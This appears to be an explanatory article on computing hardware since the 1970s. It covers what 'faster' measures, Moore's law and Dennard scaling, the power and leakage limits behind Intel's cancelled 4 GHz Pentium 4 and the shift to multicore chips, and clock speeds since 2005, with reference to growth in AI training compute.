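# Trends in computing hardware since the 1970s, the limit on clock speed, and what they imply for near-term AI

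## What is measured when computers are said to get faster

Computers have become much faster, cheaper and more numerous since the early 1970s, when the first single-chip processors went on sale. For about three decades, a large part of the gain came from clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Clock speeds have risen only a little since around 2004. *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, attributes the stall mainly to the cost of power. Even so, *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that the number of operations used to train leading language models has multiplied by about five every year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all.

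The simplest version of an old argument about AI is that computers keep getting faster and will soon match the brain in raw speed, so human-level AI should follow not long after. The stall in 2004 seems to weaken this argument, while the 10,000-fold rise since 2020 seems to support it. Both can be true because "faster" refers to several different quantities, which have grown at very different rates.

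### Cycles, instructions and run time

A processor consists of transistors, electrical switches that are either on or off. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, which combine signals, and every gate takes a moment to respond. A clock signal keeps the gates in step. At each tick, the circuits take up the results of the last step and begin the next. The interval between ticks, called a cycle, lasts one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) at 1 gigahertz (GHz) and a quarter of a nanosecond at 4 GHz. A cycle must be long enough for the slowest signal to get through its chain of gates.

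An instruction is one basic command, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. A core is a unit of the processor that carries out its own stream of instructions. The time one core needs to finish a program is a product of three factors:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

*The Performance Equation*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, explains each factor in turn. The instruction count includes every instruction the core executes, so a loop of ten instructions that runs a million times counts as ten million. Cycles per instruction is an average. A core that finishes each simple instruction before starting the next usually needs four or more cycles for each. Overlapping the instructions, a technique called pipelining, lowers the average to nearly one, and starting several at once lowers it below one. Engineers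 often quote the reciprocal, instructions per cycle. Time per cycle is one divided by the clock speed. Improving one factor can have drawbacks elsewhere. With more powerful instructions, a program needs fewer of them, but each often takes more cycles, and a shorter cycle increases power use and heat.

The notes include an example in which a processor with a slower clock runs a program faster. The program has one billion instructions and initially runs on a 2.0 GHz processor. Half of the instructions take three cycles, 30% take four and 20% take five, which averages 3.7 cycles, so the run time is 1.85 seconds. The designers then cut the five-cycle instructions to four cycles. This lowers the average to 3.5, but the new circuitry reduces the clock speed to 1.9 GHz. The program now takes about 1.84 seconds. The redesigned chip is 0.43% faster, which is probably not worth the effort, according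 to the notes.

Differences between unrelated designs can be far larger. In July 2001 Steve Jobs of Apple presented a task that an 867 MHz PowerPC processor finished in 45 seconds. A 1.7 GHz Pentium 4, which had about twice the clock speed, took 82 seconds. This was a seller's demonstration and proves little about the two chips in general, but the result is consistent with the formula.

### Seven quantities that go by the same name

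The formula gives single-thread speed, which is how fast one core runs one sequential program. The National Research Council notes that this is what people have historically meant by computer performance. On standard test programs, single-thread speed rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004, roughly a hundredfold per decade, and much more slowly afterwards. It could keep rising after clock speed levelled off because designers could still increase the number of instructions completed per cycle.

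Extra cores leave the single-thread figure where it was. They help only if a program can split its work into parts that run at the same time, which is parallelism. Many programs split badly. The central operation in AI, multiplying large grids of numbers, splits very well, and so for AI the more relevant figure is usually the total number of operations a chip can do each second:

peak operations per second = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

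A hypothetical chip with 10,000 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per cycle at 1.5 GHz, has a peak speed of 30 trillion operations per second. Doubling the number of units would double that peak without any change in clock speed. The graphics processing unit (GPU), now the main hardware for AI, works on this principle.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | GHz | Work done in each cycle; number of cores |
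| Single-thread speed | Time taken on a test program | Every core but one |
| Total operations per second | FLOP/s | Whether a program can use all the units at once |
| Operations per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar | Usually electricity, cooling and buildings |
| Operations per watt | FLOP/s per watt | The price of the chip |
| Memory capacity | Bytes | How quickly the data can reach the processor |
| Installed stock | Number of chips, converted to one standard model | The speed of any single chip or program |

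A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does each second. The figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A chipmaker that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore report double the FLOP/s with the same silicon. To correct for this, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bits per number, so that a change of format alone doesn't count as an improvement.

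Operations per dollar, or price-performance, needs the most careful definition. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the theoretical peak at 32 bits by the purchase price in 2024 dollars. It excludes electricity and cooling, as well as the faster low-precision arithmetic that AI developers now mostly use. Operations per watt measures energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so operations per second per watt is the same as operations per joule. This ratio determines how much computing fits within a given limit on heat or electricity supply.

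Memory is measured by both capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data a machine can hold. Bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and processor each second, which limits how fast the arithmetic units can be supplied. A chip with ample FLOP/s but too little bandwidth spends part of its time waiting for data.

The installed stock is the combined computing power of all the chips in the world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January 2026 estimate of over 15 million H100 equivalents, drawing more than 10 gigawatts. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used here as the unit of computing power. The estimate is based on financial reports and analysts' figures, since chip makers often do not publish exact sales. Epoch AI's growth figure of 2.5 times a year refers to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and the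 installed stock need not grow at the same rate.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, depends on several of these quantities. Epoch AI attributes its growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training, and more powerful and cost-effective chips. It also estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in operations by the 3.5-fold growth in cost implies that the number of operations each dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. This rough calculation suggests that greater spending accounts for most of the 10,000-fold rise, so the growth rate can change for reasons unrelated to engineering.

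### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for the whole history of faster computers. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but it also lowers the share of chips that work, so at any time there is a number of components that makes each one cheapest. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. The evidence for this trend was thin, with only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

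Ten years later the yearly doubling had approximately held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its causes to judge whether it could last. Sixteen doublings since the first planar transistor of 1959 make a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer devices and layouts, which wasted less of the surface. Moore thought that further improvements in devices and layouts could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

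People now use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year version. The *Press Kit* from Intel, which Moore co-founded, adds the condition that cost rises only minimally. Neither paper contains the 18-month figure often associated with the law.

Dennard scaling explains why, for a long time, making transistors smaller also made them faster. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller dimensions allow a circuit to run faster for the same power per unit area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM, 1974) turned this observation into a rule. If a transistor's voltage shrinks in proportion to its dimensions, it switches faster, and its power falls in proportion to its area. A chip of the same size can then hold more transistors and run them at a higher clock speed without getting hotter.

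Manufacturers can keep fitting more transistors on a chip after the voltage stops falling, but they cannot then switch them all faster within the same limit on heat. This happened in the mid-2000s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that decades of Moore's law would have been impossible without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. The argument is persuasive for the decades when clock speeds were climbing, but it is too strong as a general claim, because transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling failed, while clock speeds stayed roughly level.

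### How a trend becomes a growth rate

Statements such as "doubles every two years" come from fitting a line. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary graph, but its logarithm climbs in a straight line. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the standard form of the method, in which Y is the quantity, t the year, α the starting level and β the slope:

Y = α × e^(βt), and therefore ln Y = ln α + βt

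A regression finds the line that lies closest to the logarithms of the data. The yearly growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + yearly growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles about every 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.49). Moore's two-year doubling is equivalent to growth of about 41% a year, and a fivefold yearly increase is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months.

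Small differences in the annual rate become large ones over time. The 49% estimate is based on twelve quarters of data, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Over ten years, performance per dollar would multiply by about 22 at the lower rate, 54 at 49%, and 159 at the upper rate. Without adjusting prices for inflation, the same data give a rate of 45% a year.

The start date can matter more than any of this, because hardware improves in jumps when a new generation of chips arrives. In the same series, price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Anyone fitting a trend line in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. Growth in the amount of AI computing power being added slowed instead, from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to about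 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

The measured growth rate also depends on which products are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year for the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year and by 62.3% for all of them, a difference that compounds to a factor of two over the 18 years they cover. For AI models the choice has had a larger effect. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) put the doubling time of training compute between 2016 and 2022 at 6 months for models of regular scale and at about 10 months for the very largest. Performance per dollar can also differ widely between the best product and the average purchase at the same time. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about two and a half times as much computing performance per dollar as the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. Part of that gap is due to accounting,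 because Google's chips are counted at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's profit.

Finally, a computer's speed can be reported as peak or measured speed. Peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. The National Research Council dismisses it as a figure that "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing" and prefers speeds measured with standard test programs, though it admits that vendors often tune their machines to the tests. Del Sozzo and colleagues still use peak figures, reasonably, because no single test covers every chip released between 2007 and 2025. This probably biases the trend. Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so for programs that move a lot of data, the speed users get can grow more slowly than peak speed for years.

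## Intel's processors from 1971 to 2004 and the cancelled 4 GHz Pentium 4

Intel released its first single-chip processor, the 4004, in November 1971. It ran at up to 740 kilohertz, or 740,000 cycles a second. In November 2004 the company released a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz, about 5,100 times as fast. Clock speed had grown by an average of just under 30% a year over those 33 years, doubling every two years and eight months. Intel had planned to release a 4 GHz version next, but had cancelled it in October 2004.

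The 4004 had 2,300 transistors and completed 60,000 instructions a second, roughly one every twelve cycles, according to *CPU DB*, a database and study that Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2012. By 1979 Intel's 8088 ran at 5 MHz. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, counts a rise in clock speed of more than 750 times in the 25 years from the 8088. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* gives 1.5 GHz for the Pentium 4 at the end of 2000, and Markoff's New York Times report, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, gives 2.2 GHz for the fastest model in February 2002. The table's figure for the 386 follows from the roughly 200-fold rise that Danowitz and colleagues report between it and the Pentium 4.

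| Date | Processor | Clock speed | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 MHz | |
| 1979 | 8088 | 5 MHz | about 28% |
| 1985 | 386 | under 20 MHz | 20 to 25% |
| End of 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 GHz | about 34% |
| February 2002 | Pentium 4 | 2.2 GHz | nearly 40% |
| November 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz | about 22% |

Intel's clock speeds grew fastest between 1985 and early 2002, and growth had already slowed by the time Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. Danowitz and colleagues, who look at all manufacturers together, find that clock speeds stagnated from about 2000. That date is too early for Intel, whose top desktop clock speed more than doubled over the next four years.

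The number of transistors grew faster than clock speed. Intel's online catalogue still lists a 4.00 GHz Pentium 4 with 169 million transistors on 135 square millimetres of silicon, though the listing is not evidence that Intel ever sold one. The chip has about 73,000 times as many transistors as the 4004, a doubling every two years, which is the pace Moore predicted in 1975. The extra transistors also made processors faster, but not by raising the clock speed.

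### How much of the gain came from faster transistors

Danowitz and colleagues collected the specifications of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and tried to separate the performance gains due to faster-switching transistors from those due to designs that made better use of them. Comparing an old chip directly with a new one mixes the two effects, so the researchers estimated how fast a 1985 design would run if it were manufactured on a modern production line.

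Their yardstick is the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, needs to switch four others like itself. Other gates have sped up at a similar rate, so this one delay can stand for all of them:

estimated new clock speed = old clock speed × (old gate delay ÷ new gate delay)

If gates now respond in a tenth of the time, the old design would run at ten times its old clock speed. The method ignores delays in the wires, which the researchers admit is slightly optimistic. Main memory has sped up much less than logic gates. A core with twice the clock speed waits just as long for its data, so its programs usually don't finish twice as fast. To keep the share of time lost to waiting constant, the researchers give the old design a larger cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and quadruple its size for each doubling of the clock speed. They include the extra area and power in the old design's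 totals.

They measure performance with scores on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs, and convert the scores of older chips from earlier versions of the tests. Any improvement that faster gates can't explain must come from design or software. Starting from the 386, they find that faster gates contributed nearly the same amount as design and software combined.

The researchers estimate that design and software have improved performance about a hundredfold since the 386. They also estimate that if clock speed had risen no faster than gate speed, processors would have been running at only about 500 MHz in 2012, a 25- to 30-fold increase from a starting point of under 20 MHz. On a logarithmic scale, faster transistors would then account for a little over 40% of the total improvement. Some of the rest came from software rather than hardware. Scores on one program in the test set, Libquantum,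 rose 18-fold on the same Intel design because compilers, which translate programs into instructions, got better at optimizing its central loop. Many of the newer "single-core" scores may also have benefited from software that spreads the work over several cores. These two distortions mostly affect chips made after 2004, so they have little effect on the main result for the Pentium 4 era.

### Shorter pipeline stages

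Gate speed alone would have allowed a clock speed of only 500 MHz, even by 2012. The Pentium 4 ran at more than seven times that speed in 2004, mostly because of pipelining.

To execute an instruction, a core fetches it from memory, decodes it, reads the numbers it needs, does the arithmetic and stores the result. In a pipelined core, each of these steps is a stage with its own circuits, and small storage cells between the stages hold each intermediate result until the next tick of the clock. While the arithmetic circuits work on one instruction, other circuits read the numbers for the next. A clock cycle only has to be as long as the slowest stage, so dividing the same work into more and shorter stages lets the clock tick faster with no change in the transistors. The 386 had two stages. Prescott, the version of the Pentium 4 that Intel introduced in 2004, had more than 30. Better circuits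 for addition, branching and caches shortened the stages further.

Dividing an instruction's work into more stages brings diminishing returns. In a hypothetical core, an instruction needs 100 gate delays of logic, and the storage cells add three more to every stage. A cycle then lasts 53 gate delays with two stages, 13 with ten, and about 6.3 with 30. Going from ten stages to 30 therefore only roughly doubles the clock speed.

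The program's speed increases by even less than the clock speed. Programs contain many branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. To keep the pipeline full, the core guesses which way the branch will go. After a wrong guess, it discards the instructions behind the branch and starts again, and a longer pipeline holds more of them. If one instruction in a hundred is a wrongly guessed branch, and each wrong guess wastes as many cycles as there are stages, the average rises from 1 cycle per instruction to 1.1 with ten stages and 1.3 with 30. Doubling the clock speed then makes the program only about 1.7 times as fast. This helps to explain how a Pentium 4 could be slower than a PowerPC with half its clock speed.

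A stage also has a minimum length, because it must contain at least a few gates to do anything useful. Danowitz and colleagues cite research from 2002 that put the best length for speed alone at six to eight gate delays. Designers could raise clock speeds a lot by shortening the long stages of the 386, but only until they reached that minimum. This part of the growth in clock speed between 1985 and 2004 would therefore have ended soon even if heat had not been a problem, but heat stopped it earlier. Shorter stages need extra storage cells, which switch at every tick, and Danowitz and colleagues conclude that designs with very short cycles, though possible and perhaps the fastest, waste too much energy. After 2004 the industry returned to shorter pipelines that do more work in each stage.

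### The power equation and one shrink

Each time a gate switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, meaning the electric charge that its wires and transistors store for each volt. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Multiplying by how often it happens gives the power:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the average fraction of circuits that switch in a cycle. It depends on the design and the program, so shrinking the transistors doesn't change it. Frequency is the clock speed.

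Chip makers typically shrank the dimensions of a transistor by a factor of about 1.4 from one manufacturing generation to the next. Its area then halves, because 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2, and twice as many transistors fit on the same silicon. The capacitance of each one falls by 1.4. Under Dennard scaling the voltage falls by 1.4 too, while the clock speed rises by the same factor. What happens to the heat depends almost entirely on the voltage:

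| After one shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage² | ÷ 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| **Power per unit area** | **unchanged** | **× 2** | **× 1.4** |

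If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed rises, a chip's heat output doubles with each generation, so after three generations a 50-watt chip becomes a 400-watt chip of the same size. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat still increases if all the new transistors switch as often as the old ones.

Voltage never followed Dennard's rule closely. Processors ran at 5 volts until features shrank to about 0.6 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), because common logic chips used 5 volts and nobody worried much about power. The standard then became 3.3 volts. Danowitz and colleagues find that voltage fell roughly with the square root of feature size from about 0.5 micrometres down to 0.13, and more slowly below that. Manufacturers accepted the extra heat because a higher voltage made gates faster and circuits less sensitive to noise and manufacturing variations. At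 the square-root rate, heat per unit area rises by a factor of about 1.4 with each shrink.

The effect accumulated over two decades. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose about 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues work out what this should have done to power density, the power per unit area:

16 × 200 ÷ 4² = 200

The factor of 16 arises because each transistor's capacitance fell 16-fold while 256 times as many fitted in the same area. Had Dennard scaling held exactly, voltage would also have fallen 16-fold and clock speed would have risen 16-fold, and the result would have been 1 instead of 200. Voltage fell only fourfold, which accounts for a factor of 16 in the difference, and clock speed rose 200-fold, which accounts for the remaining 12.5. On this reckoning, the extra increase in clock speed, which designers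 achieved mostly through shorter pipeline stages, contributed almost as much to the heat problem as the insufficient drop in voltage.

Measured power density rose by a factor of 32 between the 386 and 2005, well short of 200. Engineers had avoided the rest of the increase with methods such as clock gating, which lowers activity by stopping the clock in idle circuits. The researchers compared the power of real chips with that of a 386 design scaled up to the same performance and found an eightfold saving. By 2012 that saving had stopped growing, which they considered a bad sign.

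### Why the voltage stopped falling

A lower voltage saves a lot of power, but in 2004 leakage made it impractical to lower the voltage further. Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off.

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, and its switching speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage therefore slows the transistor unless the threshold is lowered too. But the threshold also acts as an energy barrier that keeps the transistor off. Because heat gives electrons a spread of energies, a few always get over the barrier, and their number grows exponentially as it falls. Leakage current rises about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The 60-millivolt figure is a limit set by the thermal energy of electrons at room temperature, and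 shrinking the transistor does not improve it.

One full Dennard shrink would lower a transistor's threshold from 0.4 volts to about 0.29 volts and increase leakage between 14- and 80-fold, before allowing for the transistor's smaller width. A second shrink, to 0.2 volts, would raise leakage to between 90 and 1,800 times the original level. Manufacturers could tolerate a few such steps when leakage was a negligible part of total power. Danowitz and colleagues put it at around 30% of switching power in a well-optimized modern design, and at that level manufacturers could not tolerate even one more tenfold increase. Leakage also rises as a chip gets hotter, and the extra leakage heats the chip further.

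Current also leaked through the insulation under the control terminal, which manufacturers had thinned as they shrank the rest of the transistor. In a November press release, Intel (2001) described experimental transistors with insulation 0.8 nanometres thick, about three layers of atoms, and warned that current through this layer was becoming one of the largest drains on a chip's power. Its researchers had a new insulating material that cut the leak more than 10,000-fold. Two years later, when Intel (2003) presented new materials for both the insulation and the terminal, it still called leakage a growing problem for chip makers. Better insulation was a solution to this part of the problem, but it did not remove the trade-off between leakage and threshold voltage, so it could not restore the old rate of voltage reduction.

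Engineers outside Intel had reached the same view. In 2004 Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems group, said that "Classical scaling is dead", according to *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, the Kurzweil Library's summary of a New York Times report. He explained that everyone had previously made chips faster simply by shrinking them.

### Intel's forecasts of 10 and 20 GHz

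Only a few years earlier, Intel had publicly forecast 10 GHz processors. The forecast goes back to a company press release of 11 December 2000, which Miller (2000), in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, copied to a mailing list the same day. Intel had made a transistor with features 30 nanometres wide, and expected to use such transistors "within the next five to 10 years" in processors with more than 400 million of them, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported the same figures in the trade press two days later.

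In a June press release, Intel (2001) presented a 20-nanometre transistor and made a bolder forecast, that processors with a billion transistors would run at close to 20 GHz in about 2007. Robert Chau, who directed its transistor research, said that silicon development was accelerating. By December the projection was 20 to 25 GHz by 2007, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001).

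Intel's first forecast, 10 GHz in five to ten years, was an ordinary extrapolation of a trend that had held for three decades, and it failed because the trend ended. Starting from the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, reaching 10 GHz would have required growth of 46% a year over five years, or 21% a year over ten. At the long-run rate of just under 30%, Intel would have reached 10 GHz in early 2008, well within that period. The second forecast, 20 GHz by 2007, was more aggressive because it required growth of about 50% a year for six years, starting from the 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 of mid-2001.

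In February 2002, Markoff reported that Intel engineers had run part of a processor at 10 GHz at room temperature, which he took as a sign that the recent growth in speed would accelerate. The industry's official roadmap also gave grounds for optimism. One crucial dimension of the transistor had already shrunk to 90 nanometres, compared with a forecast of 140 at best in the edition two years earlier. But in the Pentium 4 of the time, the portions corresponding to Intel's test circuit ran at 4.4 GHz, twice the speed of the chip as a whole. At the same ratio, a complete processor built around the experimental circuit would have run at about 5 GHz. The test of a single fast module was also little evidence of whether a whole chip full of such circuits could be cooled.

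Intel's researchers knew that heat was a problem. In the November 2001 release, Gerald Marcyk, the company's director of components research, said that "Power and heat are the biggest issues for this decade." His stated goal was a chip with 25 times as many transistors as current processors, running at ten times the speed with no increase in power. By the power equation, the average energy each transistor uses per cycle would have to fall 250-fold. If voltage shrinks together with dimensions, that energy falls with the cube of the shrink, so making everything 6.3 times smaller would be enough. At a fixed voltage, the energy falls only in direct proportion to the shrink, so everything would have to become 250 times smaller. Lower activity could have made up part of the difference, especially if much of the chip was cache, which is idle most of the time. Still, the forecast depended on voltage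 continuing to fall, which was the part of the old pattern already weakening. The confident forecasts of December 2000 and June 2001 included no estimate of the power a 10 or 20 GHz chip would draw.

### The cancellations of 2004

Intel's plans for 2005 had included Tejas, a desktop successor to Prescott, and Jayhawk, a related chip for small servers. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported on 7 May 2004 that the company had dropped both. Bill Kircos, an Intel spokesman, told eWeek that dual-core chips, which have two cores on one piece of silicon, would be ready sooner than planned, so it made no sense for customers to adopt Tejas first. The official explanation did not mention a physical limit, and Kircos denied to IT World Canada that engineering or manufacturing difficulties lay behind the decision. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* said dual-core chips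 had been brought forward by 12 to 18 months, but suspected trouble with power consumption in the new 90-nanometre manufacturing process. Other reports at the time said that Tejas and Jayhawk drew even more power than Prescott.

Within days Intel's president, Paul Otellini, gave a franker account, blaming "thermal considerations" for what he called a "hard right-hand turn", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. He said Intel would otherwise have run into a "power wall", since nobody can ship a 150-watt desktop processor. CRN itself put Tejas in the range of 100 watts. Otellini said all of Intel's processor development would be multi-core from then on. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), which quotes at length from the New York Times, reports that he described the change to Wall Street analysts as "a very hard toggle of our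 product line".

Intel kept the 4 GHz Pentium 4, a faster version of the existing Prescott, in its plans for a few more months. At the end of July it postponed the chip from late 2004 to the first quarter of 2005. Morgenstern (2004), in *Intel Delays Highest-Speed Pentiums*, reported that the company was reviewing all its processors from top to bottom. On 14 October Intel cancelled the chip. A spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, said only that this was the right decision for Intel and its customers (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), while an outside analyst cited power and heat. The 3.8 GHz model would remain the fastest, and Intel planned to improve it by doubling its cache to two megabytes.

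Few users would have noticed the 5% difference between 3.8 and 4 GHz, but the announcement mattered because clock speed had been Intel's main selling point for years. According to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004), executives had explained every couple of months that multimedia programs needed ever faster chips. Kircos conceded that the cancellation was an "exclamation point" on a shift that had been under way for two or three years. The Register still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel did not do so that year.

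Craig Barrett, the chief executive, explained the decision the following week at an industry conference in Florida, where he got down on his knees before more than 6,000 technology managers and begged forgiveness (Taipei Times, 2004). He said that a manufacturer could keep running transistors faster, but "That just eats up more power" (Pallatto, 2004, *Intel CEO*). It could also use the transistors for something else, such as more cache or another core. Barrett insisted that Moore's law would continue for another ten to 15 years. He told Gibson (2004, *Intels Barrett*) that Intel would build on its most power-efficient designs and "leave the speed game on the side".

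Intel's management and design choices may have contributed to the cancellation, alongside the physical limits. By the Taipei Times's count, management mistakes had led the company to scrap or delay five projects. It also had a record inventory of unsold chips, and its share price was down by 34%. Intel had also chosen to give Prescott a very long pipeline, and other designs coped better with heat. Barrett said that the Pentium M, Intel's laptop processor, was far more efficient, and IBM's latest chip for Apple drew less power than comparable Intel chips although it too used 90-nanometre manufacturing. A better-run company with a different design might well have sold a 4 GHz processor in 2005.

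It would not have got to 10 GHz, however. In CPU DB, which covers many manufacturers, voltage flattens for all of them. The National Research Council's industry-wide review found that chip power had risen exponentially for years and then levelled off. The review also mentioned IBM's 4.7 GHz Power6 as a possible exception to the stall in clock speed, so 4 GHz was not an absolute barrier. Higher speeds were available to buyers who would pay for the electricity and cooling, but each further step needed more power than most buyers would accept. Intel's mistakes explain why its stall came at 3.8 GHz and was so embarrassing, but they explain little about why clock speeds stalled across the industry.

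### The case for two cores

The power equation also explains why two slower cores looked better than one fast one. A circuit with a slower clock can usually work at a lower voltage. If a designer reduces both by 20%, the core's power falls to 0.8 × 0.8² of what it was, or about half. Two such cores together draw about as much power as the original, and if a program can keep both busy, they do 1.6 times the work. The gigahertz race required large increases in power for the same reason. Where a faster clock needs a proportionally higher voltage, 20% more speed takes about 73% more power.

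Intel could instead have spent the extra transistors on a single, more elaborate core, as had been usual until then. Danowitz and colleagues removed the effect of faster gates and found that performance had risen with roughly the 0.37th power of the number of transistors, so a core with twice as many was only about 29% faster. A core with twice the area was about 38% faster. Using the same transistors for two separate cores could improve performance by up to 100%, but only on work that divides into two parts. In May 2004, Otellini gave examples of such work, with one core handling the user interface while another took care of security or decoded high-definition video.

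The change also required Intel to market its processors on features other than clock speed. In CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors*, an Intel marketing manager listed larger caches and dual cores among the features that would now add to a product's value. Software companies had to adapt their prices too, because many charged by the processor. Barrett argued that charging for every core would deprive users of the benefit of Moore's law, and he praised Microsoft for deciding in October 2004 to charge for each chip, however many cores it contained.

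By March 2005 Intel was about to ship its first dual-core desktop processors, the Pentium D and the Pentium Extreme Edition 840. It expected more than 70% of the processors it shipped at the end of 2006 to have two cores, according to ADTmag's *Intels Barrett Gives Final Keynote as CEO* (2005). For three decades, old programs had run faster on new Intel chips. From then on, much of the improvement would reach only programs written to divide their work between cores.

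## Processors since 2005 and whether clock speed has reached its limit

In November 2004 the fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 GHz. As of December 2026, the highest factory-set clock speed on any processor is 6.2 GHz, on Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in March 2024. Clock speed has therefore risen 63% in 22 years, or slightly more than 2% a year. At that rate it doubles every 31 years, whereas between 1971 and 2004 it doubled every two years and eight months. If the earlier growth of just under 30% a year had continued, the fastest processors would now run at about 1,100 GHz.

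| Date | Processor | Highest factory clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2008 | IBM Power6, for servers | 5.0 GHz |
| 2012 | IBM zEC12, a mainframe | 5.5 GHz |
| 2013 | AMD FX-9590, the first 5 GHz desktop chip | 5.0 GHz |
| 2018 | Intel Core i7-8086K | 5.0 GHz |
| September 2022 | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 5.7 GHz |
| January 2023 | Intel Core i9-13900KS | 6.0 GHz |
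| March 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz |
| October 2024 | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 5.7 GHz |
| 2026 | AMD EPYC 9006 ("Venice"), for servers | 5.0 or 5.3 GHz |
| Leak, not yet on sale | Intel Nova Lake | 5.5 GHz |
| Leak, not yet on sale | AMD Zen 6 for desktops | above 6 GHz |

Even 2% a year overstates recent growth in clock speed, because most of the newer figures are boost speeds, which one or two cores reach for a short time when temperature and power limits allow. The Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz whenever it was working, while the clock speed that Intel guarantees for the main cores of the 14900KS under sustained load is only 3.2 GHz. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) found that just one core of a Core i9-14900K could hold the advertised 6.0 GHz. The other fast cores reached 5.7 GHz, and sometimes a core dropped to 4.7 GHz after running for a while, for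 reasons the tester could not establish. IBM's mainframes, which run at full speed all the time, ran at 5.5 GHz in 2012, and the z17 of 2025 again runs at 5.5 GHz.

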